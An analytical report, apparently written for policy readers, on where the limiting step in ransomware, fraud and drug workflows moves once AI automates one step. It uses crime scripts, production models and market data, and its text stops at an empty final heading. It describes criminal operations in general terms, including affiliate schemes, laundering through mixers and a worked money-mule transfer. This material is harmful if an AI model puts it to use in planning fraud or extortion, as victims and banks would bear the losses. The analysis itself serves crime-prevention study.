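# Where the binding constraint moves after AI automates one step of a harmful workflow

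## The question and its terms

A harmful workflow is the chain of steps from preparing a crime or attack to causing the harm or making the profit. Ransomware, online fraud and drug trafficking are examples. A trafficker needs chemicals, somewhere to make the drug, transport, dealers, and a way to use the money. If any one of these steps fails, the others are wasted, so the hardest step limits what the whole chain can produce.

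AI can make some steps easier, especially those that consist of writing, programming or talking to people. The effect on total harm depends on the other steps. If AI eases the step that limited output, output grows until it meets another constraint, such as money laundering, physical work or the risk of detection. How much it grows depends on how far away that next limit is and whether AI loosens it too. The answer matters for policy because governments and companies can restrict AI models or strengthen the obstacles later in the workflow.

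### Ransomware from first access to spendable money

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Many groups also copy the data and threaten to publish it, and some rely on that threat alone. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA), divides an attack into functions that different criminals can perform and sell to one another.

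It begins with initial access, which means getting into a victim's computer system. Offenders usually gather stolen passwords and vulnerable machines in bulk, then look for the ones that lead somewhere profitable, rather than choosing one company and targeting it. Specialists known as initial access brokers do much of this sorting. According to the NCSC and NCA, criminal marketplaces sell most stolen credentials for under $100, while a broker who has confirmed access to a valuable corporate network can resell it for thousands. Finding a way in takes some skill, but much of that markup presumably pays for labour.

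Someone then has to use the foothold to take control of the network, copy the data and start the encryption. Technical skill matters most at this stage. The ransomware itself is a smaller obstacle. The NCSC and NCA do not consider it hard to write, and they mention one strain whose source code was on sale for $2,000.

Extortion requires other abilities, because criminals must reach the victim, apply pressure and negotiate, sometimes for weeks. *Ransomware: Extortion Is My Business*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, mentions outsourced negotiators and call centres. Much of this is office work. In *Inside ransomware groups*, Phipps and Nurse (2026) review earlier studies of leaked messages from the group Conti, which describe a workforce with customer-service and management skills much like those of an ordinary large business. Victims must also trust that they will get something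 for their money, or they have little reason to pay. That may be one reason all three groups that Phipps and Nurse compared put effort into building a brand. The payment rate is the share of extortion victims who pay.

Victims pay ransoms almost exclusively in cryptocurrency, according to *Countering Ransomware Financing* (2023) from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. The offender then holds a sum that anyone can follow on a public ledger and that few shops accept. Laundering hides where the money came from, for instance through mixers, which split and pool many users' coins. Cash-out turns stolen or extorted value into money the offender can spend without it being reversed or traced. Staff at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, found no complete picture of the process from attack to cash-out,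 so they drew their own in *Mapping the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (2022). Brammer's later version, in *Mapping Threat Actor Behavior in the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (2023), marks which routes run through regulated businesses and which through unregulated or noncompliant ones.

Cash-out requires, above all, an account that a bank or exchange will accept, and therefore either a verified identity or a business willing to overlook the lack of one. In bank fraud, the identity often belongs to a money mule, a person who knowingly or unknowingly receives criminal money in their account and passes it on. An excellent programmer may still lack access to such an account, and Lusthaus observes in *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025) that some forms of cash-out take almost no technical ability.

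Ransomware involves almost no physical goods, so it is a poor guide to crimes that depend on them. A drug producer, for example, needs precursors, the chemicals from which an illegal drug is made, and someone has to buy, move and process them.

### Crime scripts and the trade in single steps

In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), the criminologist Derek Cornish began the practice of describing a crime as a sequence of steps. He borrowed the idea of a script from the cognitive scientists Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who had used it to explain how people know what to do in a restaurant: enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave. A crime script likewise has scenes, each with its own roles, props and locations. Its general sequence is preparation, entry to the setting, the main act, the aftermath and exit.

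Cornish's practical aim was to help situational crime prevention, which tries to make offences harder, riskier or less rewarding rather than change the offender's character. A full list of a crime's steps is also a list of places to intervene. It also guards against a professional bias. Professional car theft runs from the theft itself through concealment and disguise to marketing and disposal. Cornish pointed out that police interest in detection could draw attention to how thieves disguise the cars, at the expense of information useful for preventing the thefts. Similarly, Lusthaus remarks that public attention to cybercrime often focuses on the hacking.

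Two of Cornish's cautions carry over to AI. The first is that similar crimes can differ in detail, so a conclusion about one may not hold for another. Stealing a car for a joyride and stealing one for export, for example, share a scene and little else. The second is that offenders' scripts change, mainly because obstacles lead them to develop new techniques and detours. Displacement is offenders' shift to another method, supplier, place or target when one is blocked, and any estimate of a control's effect has to allow for it.

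Ekblom and Gill (2015), who use the approach themselves, found in *Rewriting the Script* that its underlying psychological idea is unclear and too narrow for the research that now rests on it. That objection matters little here, because the argument about limits depends on the sequence of steps and not on the offender's psychology. Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2023), in *Your files have been encrypted*, used the method this way to lay out ransomware attacks stage by stage, including the parts that groups outsource and the exchanges and mixers that help them launder money. A more serious gap for this report is that a script gives the order of the steps but no quantities, such as how many people can perform each step or at what price.

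Markets supply some of that information, because criminals increasingly buy steps from one another. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) contrasts an early spammer, who had to run the entire business from mailing lists and web hosting to card payments and customer service, with a later seller of counterfeit handbags on Twitter. The handbag seller buys fake accounts from a supplier, who in turn pays for internet connections, phone numbers and people to solve the puzzles meant to keep out automated sign-ups. A separate organisation takes the customer's payment and arranges delivery. The paper distinguishes "profit centers", the activities that bring in money from victims, from "support centers", which sell to other criminals and depend on that money to survive.

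Ransomware has followed the same pattern. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group maintains the software and the negotiation site, and affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. NCSC and NCA put the core group's cut at roughly 45% until shortly before 2023 and report that it fell as more such groups competed for affiliates. *Ransomware: Extortion Is My Business* gives the affiliate's usual share as about 70%. These figures suggest that the ability to take over a network is the scarcer contribution and gives affiliates more bargaining power.

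An offender who buys a step from a specialist needs less skill and labour but has to trust the seller. Lusthaus, who interviewed almost 250 investigators, security professionals and former offenders over seven years of fieldwork in 20 countries, treats this as the industry's central puzzle, because anonymous strangers trade on a large scale although they cannot sue one another and can rarely threaten violence. Reputation on forums and enforcement by forum administrators partly make up for this. An AI model that did the specialist's work might spare the offender both the fee and the risk of a partner who cheats or informs.

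### Binding constraints and chokepoints

The binding constraint is the step that currently limits the output of the whole workflow, so easing any other step changes little. A chokepoint is a step that many offenders depend on, few suppliers provide, and offenders can replace only slowly or at high cost. People often use the terms interchangeably, but they don't always describe the same step.

Suppose brokers offer 100 usable accesses a month, affiliates have the time and skill to exploit 20 of them, and a quarter of the victims pay, which makes five ransoms. All five pass through a single exchange that doesn't check where money comes from and could handle 15. The affiliates' work is the binding constraint, so neither more accesses nor a second exchange would raise the total. The exchange has spare capacity, but it is still a chokepoint because if the police close it, the offenders cannot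 spend any of the ransoms until they find a replacement. The binding constraint therefore helps predict the effect of reducing the time and skill a step requires, while the chokepoint helps predict the effect of a blockade.

Now suppose that AI takes over most of the affiliates' work and they can exploit all 100 accesses. If a quarter of victims still pay, there are 25 ransoms, of which the exchange handles 15. Criminal income has tripled, and the exchange has become the binding constraint as well as a chokepoint. Had it been able to handle only six, the same advance in AI would have raised income by a fifth. (Formal models of bottlenecks refine this arithmetic, chiefly by letting offenders shift effort and money between steps.)

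The example also shows that harm can rise without a matching rise in profit. In both versions the number of organisations attacked rises from 20 to 100, because ransomware victims suffer the damage before anyone launders the ransom. A limit on cash-out protects victims only indirectly, by making further attacks not worth the effort. In drug trafficking, by contrast, a shortage of precursors occurs before the harm and so prevents it.

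### Two positions on what AI changes

A model-level restriction limits an AI model or access to it. It may be a refusal that the developer trains into the model, a filter that catches misuse, an account ban, release to selected customers only, or a decision to withhold the model's weights, the numerical parameters that others would need to run it. A downstream control acts on a later step of the workflow, such as identity checks at an exchange, a bank's delay on a suspicious transfer, licensing of chemicals, or detection by police. Such a control works the same way whether the offender used AI, hired a specialist or did the earlier work unaided.

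Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes AI tools as lowering the barrier to entry for cybercriminals and helping them work at larger scale. Readers can accept that and still disagree about how it affects total harm.

One position is that automating a step mostly moves the limit and changes total harm very little. Either the work AI does well was seldom what held criminals back, or the next limit is only slightly higher, as with the exchange that can handle six ransoms. Extra phishing messages or intrusions then pile up before a later step that needs a real bank account, a trusted partner or a drum of chemicals. This position implies that downstream controls provide most of the protection, and that restricting models inconveniences legitimate users for a small gain.

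According to the other position, harm rises until another step limits it, and AI then loosens that limit too. The remaining steps may have a lot of spare capacity before the next one binds, and that step may consist largely of work that AI can do. For example, identity checks rely partly on documents and faces, which software can imitate, and recruiting money mules depends on persuasive conversation. If so, a downstream control only delays the rise in harm, while a restriction on the model has the advantage of acting on several steps at once.

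The disagreement is about two quantities, how much spare capacity there is before the next limit and how much of the next step AI can perform. Both could differ from crime to crime, so Cornish's warning against generalising applies. The first position might hold for synthetic drugs but not for fraud.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence settles the question. Theory can show how much output should rise under given assumptions, but not which assumptions hold. Prices and numbers of suppliers in criminal markets indicate which steps are scarce where researchers can observe those markets, but Thomas and colleagues caution that criminals who avoid forums or keep every step in-house go unseen. Official and industry statistics come closest to measuring total harm, but they have large gaps. *Ransomware: Extortion Is My Business* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity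 agency examined 623 ransomware incidents in 2022 and had no information on how the attackers got in for 594 of them. Counts taken from the sites where gangs publish stolen data leave out victims who paid. A rising total also cannot, by itself, separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in the same years. Natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a bank's withdrawal or a new chemical law suddenly blocks a step, reveal whether that step was a chokepoint and how quickly displacement undid the effect, but they involve making a step harder, whereas AI makes one easier. Controlled experiments measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance at a task that comes from using AI. They isolate the effect of AI better than any other method, but usually for only one step, and with volunteers who are not criminals and do not have to launder any proceeds. Field observation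 draws on AI developers' records of misuse, court cases and what offenders write to each other. It captures real crimes, but is biased towards offenders who were caught or who talk.

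## Theory: how much output rises when one step becomes cheap

How much output rises when one step becomes cheaper depends on how the steps combine. Three simple models cover most of the possibilities. With ordinary-looking inputs, they give output of 1.3, 2.5 and 4.5 times its old level, so the choice of model can matter more than how good AI is at the step.

### Fixed proportions

Suppose a ransomware group can manage 100 break-ins, 150 negotiations and 130 cash-outs a month, and every ransom takes one of each. (Real victims often refuse to pay, but a constant payment rate would only rescale the numbers.) The group's output is its smallest capacity:

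ransoms = min(100, 150, 130) = 100

If AI multiplies the break-ins by ten, output rises 30%, to min(1,000, 150, 130) = 130, and the other 870 break-ins earn nothing. Multiplying the original number of break-ins by a hundred would give the same 130. Economists call this fixed proportions, because extra units of one input can't make up for a shortage of another.

With 101 cash-outs available, the same AI would have raised output by only 1%. With 900, it would have raised output by 50%, because negotiation would then have limited output to 150. The gain also depends on which other steps AI eases. Once break-ins are unlimited, making negotiation unlimited too leaves output at 130, whereas making cash-out unlimited instead raises it to 150.

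Within a single group, the gap in capacity between steps is probably small. A manager who pays four negotiators but has work for three will presumably let one go, so the capacities of the steps a group staffs itself should drift towards equality. Large spare capacity is more likely in steps that many groups share or buy by the job, such as laundering through an exchange that serves anyone.

### Amdahl's law

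Fixed capacities suit specialists who cannot do one another's work. In a small group the same people may do everything, and time saved on one step goes to the others. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the equivalent problem for computers in 1967: extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel, and the remainder sets a ceiling. If a step takes a share p of the labour and becomes k times as fast, output per worker rises by a factor of

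1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

In a crew of ten where six people work on break-ins, p is 0.6. If break-ins stop needing any labour, all ten can work on the steps that four used to handle, and output rises to 10/4, or 2.5 times what it was. No improvement in break-ins alone can raise it further. Doubling their speed gives 1.4 times the original output and a tenfold speed-up gives 2.2 times, so most of the gain comes from early improvements in the AI.

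*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives measured times from a factory. One operator making electric motors spent about 319 seconds per cycle: 73 dipping circuit boards, 163 soldering cables and 84 on inspection. A robot then took over the soldering. By Amdahl's law, that could at most roughly double the operator's output, and the actual gain is presumably smaller because the operator still has to load the robot and restart it after faults. *Augment Engineering* (2026), which proposes a method for coordinating several AI tools, applies the law to office work, where people check what passes from one tool to the next and faster tools do not shorten those checks. An offender who can't rely on an AI's work without checking it is also limited by the time the checks take.

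### Multiplied success probabilities

Attempts can also fail. Michael Kremer built his O-ring model of 1993 on that fact and named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Production in the model needs several essential tasks, and, as the economist Joshua Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a weak link reduces the value of the whole effort. In the simplest version each step succeeds with some probability, independently of the others, and the chance of completing the workflow is the product:

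success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a group gets into a network in 20% of attempts, and its two later steps succeed 50% and 40% of the time. It completes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4% of its attempts. If AI raises the success rate of the first step to 90%, the group completes 18%, which is 4.5 times as many. The ratio is 4.5 whatever the later probabilities are, because they cancel out.

The two later steps still determine how much crime the improvement adds. In a thousand attempts, this group goes from 40 successes to 180, while a beginner who manages each of the later steps only 10% of the time goes from 2 to 9. The same 4.5-fold increase adds far more successes for people who are already competent at the other steps, which complicates the common worry that AI mainly empowers novices.

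Modest help with many steps also compounds. A workflow of five steps that each succeed 60% of the time succeeds in 8% of cases. If each step's success rate rises by half, to 90%, the workflow succeeds in 59% of cases, more than seven times as often. If the steps instead had fixed capacities, raising each capacity by half would raise output by only half.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's attention to the model. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. In the example above, suppose the hours saved on break-ins let the group raise the success rates of its later steps from 50% and 40% to 60% and 50%. The overall success rate is then 27%, nearly seven times the original.

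Gans and Goldfarb also find that adoption can come in jumps, with several tools adopted at once, even when the tools improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the return on automating others. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reaches a similar result for a different reason. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones, so people keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster therefore adds little or no output, and automating the rest adds more. If criminal work is like this, a few years in which AI made little visible difference would be weak evidence about later years.

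The 4.5 figure assumes that the additional break-ins are as lucrative as the old ones. They may well be less so, for instance because AI makes it practical to attack small firms with little money. If the extra victims pay half as often as the original ones, the gain falls from 4.5 times to 2.75 times.

### Why the answers differ

All three models can describe the same group. Suppose its 100 monthly break-ins come from 500 attempts with a 20% success rate. If the success rate rose to 90%, the group would have 450 break-ins, and under the O-ring model it would collect 4.5 times as many ransoms. But it can still cash out only 130 a month. Multiplying the steps' success probabilities gives the right answer only when the later steps can handle any number of cases without their success rates falling.

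Under both Amdahl's law and fixed proportions, every ransom needs every step. The difference is whether the people AI frees can do the remaining work. Someone who used to break into networks can perhaps learn to negotiate, but can't help with cash-out if the shortage is of bank accounts rather than working hours.

The rise in output also depends heavily on whether an offender can retry a failed step. A fraudster whose message fails can send another, so raising the success rate from 20% to 90% cuts the average number of tries from 5 to 1.1. This saves labour as Amdahl's law describes. If failure alerts the victim, loses the money or leads to an arrest, the offender can't try again, and the chance of completing the whole workflow is the product of the steps' success probabilities.

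Precursors, laboratory space and verified accounts come closest to fixed proportions, since a kilogram of precursor makes only so much of a drug however many people work with it. Amdahl's law roughly fits writing messages, sorting stolen files and much of the negotiating. The O-ring model fits work in which one mistake ruins the rest, such as staying unnoticed in a network for weeks. It also fits a person planning a single attack, who cares about the chance of success and has no meaningful monthly output. Laundering fits fixed proportions because it needs accounts, and the O-ring model because a bank may freeze the money.

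### Weak links

Growth economists have recently studied the same problem for whole economies, using models that allow for cases between the extremes. The models use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. At any value below one, every task remains essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Economists call such tasks weak links.

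Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks accounted for a share s of total cost, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Their example is software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. Free, unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. The formula gives the following multiples of output for larger shares.

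| Share of cost | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 60% | 1.48 | 2.50 | 15.6 |

(The 2.50 in the bottom row matches the earlier result from Amdahl's law only by coincidence, since this formula leaves the freed workers idle.)

The formula can be used to make a rough guess about ransomware. Affiliates usually receive 70% of the ransom. If that is taken as their share of costs, and AI did their work for free, output would rise by a factor of 1.7 at σ = 0.3 and 3.3 at σ = 0.5. Neither number is very reliable, because the affiliates' cut pays for risk as well as work, the ransom is not a full account of costs, and the formula assumes competitive markets. The values of σ also come from lawful industries, for which Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how well capital replaces labour.

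As evidence for a low σ, they note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. When a plentiful input can't substitute for scarce ones, its price falls faster than its use grows. The same should hold for any input to crime that AI makes plentiful.

Jones and Tonetti also ask how productivity would have developed if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 while existing machines kept improving. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The figure relies heavily on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, so its precision is doubtful, but the reasoning also applies to crime. Improving one step soon stops mattering, and most of the growth comes from automating further steps. An AI becoming able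 to do one more part of the workflow is therefore more worrying than another improvement in its phishing messages.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour, because machines can then expand them too. Jones and Tonetti's model also has explosive growth once automation reaches the last weak links, so the dispute is mostly about how soon that happens. In criminal workflows, however, some weak links were never labour. A verified bank account, for example, requires somebody's permission. AI can help an offender deceive whoever grants it, but automated work cannot produce the account directly.

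### Prices and new suppliers

So far we have treated the capacity of the next step as fixed. In a market, however, a shortage raises the price, and a higher price attracts suppliers. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the quantity offered rises when the price rises by 1%. When AI makes an early step of a criminal workflow easier, the elasticity of downstream supply largely determines the level at which output settles.

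The group with 1,000 break-ins, 150 negotiations and 130 cash-outs needs 15% more cash-outs to collect 150 ransoms. If launderers charge 10% of the ransom and their elasticity of supply is 2, raising the fee to 10.7% is enough to get the extra cash-outs. If the elasticity is 0.2, the fee has to double to about 20%, and some attacks are no longer worth cashing out. Cash-out binds in the sense of the simple model only when the supply of laundering barely responds to the fee.

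Autor (2026), in the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, asks whether it is correct to equate bottlenecks with rising scarcity. In criminal markets it is not always correct, because a step that limits output today can have many people ready to supply it next month. The supply of ready-made services should expand fastest. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of anonymous online markets, tries to establish which parts of cybercrime specialised suppliers sell as commodities. A software seller can serve another customer at almost no cost, but a supplier of money mules has to recruit a person for every account and replace that person when the bank closes it. The supply of mules should therefore respond more slowly, unless AI does the recruiting.

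Price also affects how much the offender gains from automating a step. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so productivity rises only afterwards, as the machines improve. An offender who replaces a hired specialist with an AI system at the same cost likewise gains nothing at first, except having one fewer accomplice to trust.

### Open entry

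*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI removes the human limit on launching attacks and could greatly increase the number of people who can launch them. Suppose ten crews share the 130 monthly cash-outs, 13 each. If AI brings in twenty more crews and cash-out capacity does not grow, each crew gets about four. The crews' total income stays the same, or falls if they bid up the launderer's fee, and the typical offender earns less. New crews should keep entering until an attack earns barely more than it costs.

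*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) expresses the attacker's expected payoff as

p × V − C

where p is the chance of success, V the value of the target and C the cost of the attack. An attack pays when V exceeds C/p. With a 5% chance of success and a cost of $1,000, only targets worth more than $20,000 are attractive. If AI lowers the cost to $200, the threshold drops to $4,000 and many smaller victims come within range. The paper makes a simplification that suits theft better than ransomware, in which the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses.

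A similar calculation in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) multiplies the profit from each victim by the number of victims and subtracts the cost of finding a software flaw and learning to use it. This explains why criminals have rarely attacked programs that few people use. If each victim yields $500, an attack that costs $50,000 to prepare needs 100 victims to break even, but one that costs $5,000 needs only ten. When lower costs lead criminals to attack less popular programs, the number of victims rises even if each attack earns little.

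### Later steps that offenders can skip, and harm that comes first

Every capacity model assumes that each crime needs every step, but offenders can sometimes rearrange the workflow to use less of the scarce step. Suppose a quarter of ransoms never go through cash-out, because the group spends the cryptocurrency directly on servers and stolen access. The 130 cash-outs could then support 173 ransoms, but the group can negotiate only 150, so negotiation becomes the limit. A surplus of break-ins can also raise the group's income by more than the 30% increase in ransoms, because the group can choose the 130 victims likely to pay most.

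AI could raise the profit from each victim by finding the most damaging files among those stolen. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* treats a lower cost of turning an attack into money as one way AI could change the economics. Attackers can avoid a later limit most completely by changing their aim. Even a tight limit on cash-out offers no protection against an attacker who wants to cause damage, because that attacker needs neither a negotiator nor a launderer.

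Offenders who do want money can also cause losses far out of proportion to their income. Suppose each ransomware attack costs the victim $200,000 in lost business, plus $100,000 if the victim pays. The original 100 attacks, all paid, cost victims $30 million a month. After AI, 1,000 attacks and 130 payments cost $213 million, about seven times as much, because the 870 unpaid attacks still cause $200,000 each in lost business. The criminals' income rises by 30%. A rational group might stop at 130 attacks if each one took a week of skilled work. When an attack takes almost no work, the group has little reason to stop, especially if it can't tell beforehand who will pay.

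The weak links that limit an offender's earnings can also multiply a victim's losses. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since damaging a single link can do great harm to whoever depends on the chain. A hospital that loses only its records system may have to turn patients away even though its staff and operating theatres are intact.

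### From preconditions to saturation

Formulas for a single month leave out how a crime starts and why it stops growing. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) analyses cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and uses case studies to develop a six-part framework. The first two parts are preconditions, the infrastructure a crime needs to start, and barriers to entry. The next two are the pathways by which the crime can scale up and the bottlenecks that inhibit scaling. The fifth is competition from other criminals and from defenders, including why defenders may be ineffective. The sixth is saturation, the mechanisms that finally limit growth.

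Cryptocurrency and poorly secured networks are preconditions for ransomware, and neither requires AI. The skill needed to take over a network is a barrier to entry, but affiliate schemes and access brokers lowered it before AI could help. Affiliate schemes are also the main pathway to scale. AI agents might offer another, since a group could add capacity without recruiting anyone. Cash-out and trust between partners are bottlenecks. AI can help both sides of the competition between attackers and defenders, since defenders can use it to find their own weaknesses. Saturation might come from a shortage of victims who are both badly protected and able to pay.

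The effect of automating a step can therefore depend heavily on how saturated the crime already is. In a new crime with many untouched victims, AI could set off years of growth if it supplies the skill that criminals had lacked. In a saturated crime, the same AI mostly helps criminals compete with each other. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI use in the cybercrime underground, reports some evidence that saturation is already holding back new forms of harm.

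Saturation also differs from a fixed capacity because growth itself causes it. A wave of attacks prompts firms to buy better backups, which reduces the payment rate and so lowers the limit as offenders approach it. None of the three models includes this reaction, so they will tend to overstate long-run gains where victims learn quickly.

In this framework, finance can also be a constraint. Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers, notes that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to fund new products and services from its profits. Growth is slow when a gang has to pay each new negotiator out of earlier ransoms. An AI subscription costs much less upfront than a salary, so AI might ease the shortage of capital even where it does the job no better than a person.

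### Predictions

If AI eases one step and a later step then limits the workflow, several things should follow that researchers can look for.

1. The automated step gets cheaper. Most stolen passwords already sell for under $100, so the clearer sign would be a fall in what brokers earn for checking and sorting them.
2. The next step gets dearer. Launderers would take a larger percentage, or money mules a larger cut, by an amount that depends on the elasticity of supply.
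3. Output grows less than the automated input. Ransoms might rise, but ransoms per break-in would fall. If the two rise together over a wide range, no later step was near its limit.
4. Offenders spend a smaller share of their costs on the automated step, as American business did with computers.
5. Where entry is open, income per offender falls and the typical victim gets smaller.
6. In crimes like ransomware, where the damage precedes the payment, losses to victims grow faster than criminal income.

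A change in the price of the next step is ambiguous without the quantity. For cash-out, the combinations would suggest the following.

| Fee for cash-out | Amount cashed out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Cash-out is the binding constraint and suppliers can't respond |
| Up | Up | Demand has grown and suppliers respond at a higher cost |
| Up | Down | Something has blocked supply, such as the closure of an exchange |
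| Flat | Up | Launderers had spare capacity, or new ones enter easily |
| Down | Up | Cash-out has become easier too, perhaps because of AI |
| Down | Down | Offenders have found a way around it or have left the crime |

Any of these patterns can have other causes, so a comparison between crimes would be more convincing than a single trend. Different kinds of fraud compete for the same money mules. If AI lets one kind grow until mules run short, fraudsters who don't use AI should also pay more for mule accounts and commit fewer frauds.

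## Market measurements: prices and suppliers in fraud and spam

Fraudsters seem to have run short of money mules around 2010, before AI could help them. By then, ordinary automation had made two early steps very cheap. Malware copied bank passwords from infected computers in bulk, and botnets (networks of infected computers under one operator's control) sent billions of advertising emails. Several research groups tried to find what was holding back the rest of the business by studying what criminals charged for each step and how many suppliers could provide it. Payment systems have changed a good deal since, so the numbers are historical, but the studies cover real cases in which one step became cheap and the others did not.

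### Why a stolen password needed a mule

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2012) infers from US refund rules that a password alone can't get money out of a bank irreversibly. The Federal Reserve's Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50, and most banks refund even that. If a password were enough, a customer could send her savings to an account she secretly controlled, report a theft and collect a refund, doubling her money. Banks can only afford to promise refunds if they can reverse such transfers or show that the customer made them, so a transfer that needs only a password has to be reversible. Payments that banks can't reverse require something more, such as a signature and identity document at a counter, or a card and PIN in front of a camera.

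A thief with a password can therefore see the money in an account but can't keep it. Moving it to an account in a false name would help, but American banks require government identification and an appearance in person, and they quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money. Taking small amounts to avoid notice doesn't work well either. Stealing $10,000 in $10 transfers takes a thousand transfers, and the risk of detection must be below 0.07% per transfer for the thief to have an even chance of completing them all.

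A thief uses a mule to receive a transfer that the bank can reverse and send on one that it can't. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps 10% as commission and wires the other $8,100 to the thief. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes the same amount back from the mule.

| | Before discovery | After refund and reversal |
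|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has gained exactly what the mule has lost. If the mule can't repay, one of the banks has a bad debt. The thief used the victim's money mainly to make the mule's job look genuine and to put funds in the mule's account for a few days.

The thief's income then depends on how many mules the thief can recruit, how many transfers each one forwards before a bank intervenes, and how large the transfers are. With one $9,000 transfer each, 100 mules bring the thief $810,000, whether the thief holds a thousand passwords or a million. If banks took five transfers to react instead of one, the same mules would bring in $4.05 million. Florêncio and Herley name both mule recruitment and the banks' fraud detection as likely bottlenecks. The two are hard to separate because faster detection uses up mules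 faster.

*Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) explains why it is also difficult to get more out of each mule. A mule who receives a large sum at once may decide to keep it, and money that arrives and leaves quickly makes the account look as if it only passes money along. The mule's bank also has reason to be cautious, because if a poor customer wires away money that turns out to be stolen, the bank probably won't recover it. Allowing the payment is therefore a bit like granting a loan.

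### Prices, quantities and the 10,000-to-1 ratio

Sellers on underground markets offered bank credentials for about 5% of the account balance or less. For example, the security company Symantec found accounts it valued at $5.3 billion on offer for $163 million, or about 3%. Florêncio and Herley ask why anyone who could empty an account would sell the password so cheaply. They reason that at a price of 5%, the password thief gets 5% of the value and the person who empties the account gets 95%, so emptying it must be the harder and more valuable task.

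The 95% probably overstates what cash-out specialists earned, because many attempts fail. Suppose a buyer empties one account in ten. A password to a $5,000 account is then worth $500 on average, before the mule's commission, and a seller who charges $250 gets half of that. The low price still indicates that some step after the theft is difficult, but it doesn't show how the profit is divided.

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Florêncio and Herley had proposed a rival explanation for the low prices. Cheats were common on these markets, and buyers who can't tell good credentials from worthless ones will pay little for either. This problem, which economists call a lemon market, could keep prices low even if mules were plentiful. In *Phishing and Money Mules* they reply that cheating lowers the selling price without lowering the value of a genuine password to someone who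 can use it. That is true, but it means the price alone can't establish a shortage of mules. The prices were also only asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published study that had observed a completed sale.

Quantities are more persuasive. Researchers who took over one botnet, Torpig, found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers online crime and had interviewed more than 150 money mules, reported that most of them handled a single transfer. At one transfer per mule, emptying all the accounts would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. Even if only one account in a hundred was worth emptying, the thieves would have needed about 3,000 mules a year.

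Florêncio and Herley also quote a claim from Cisco's annual security report (2011) that stolen credentials could outnumber available mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1. Cisco sells security products, and Florêncio and Herley repeat the figure without any derivation. The phrase "could be as high as" also suggests an upper guess, so the figure shouldn't count as a measurement. Its exact size matters little, since a ratio of 100 to 1 would support the same argument.

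If mules were that scarce, criminals should have tried to recruit more of them, and Cisco did expect criminals to invest mainly in improving and expanding cash-out in 2011. Its report describes fake recruiters who advertised jobs such as "payment processor" and had answers ready about holidays and pensions. But the mule's commission is a poor measure of the shortage, because people who believe they have an ordinary job don't bargain over the risk of owing a bank $8,100. Most of the thief's cost is in finding and persuading mules, and no price list includes it.

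Phishers' choice of targets supports the same conclusion. The four largest American investment firms together managed about $4.75 trillion, yet they attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks in 2007. PayPal, which handled $12 billion of payments that year, was the target of 40% of phishing sites. Florêncio and Herley attribute the difference to PayPal being designed for sending money to strangers, which savings accounts are rarely used for. This can't be the whole explanation, because a phishing email sent at random is also more likely to reach a PayPal customer than a client of an investment firm.

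They conclude that in this situation a small reduction in password theft would not reduce fraud. The more important implication for AI is that a tool making password theft ten times easier would have added very little to total fraud, though it would have given thieves more accounts to choose from. Even that advantage was limited, because mules mostly forwarded sums just under $10,000, the level above which American banks had to file a report.

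### Krebs's objection about small businesses

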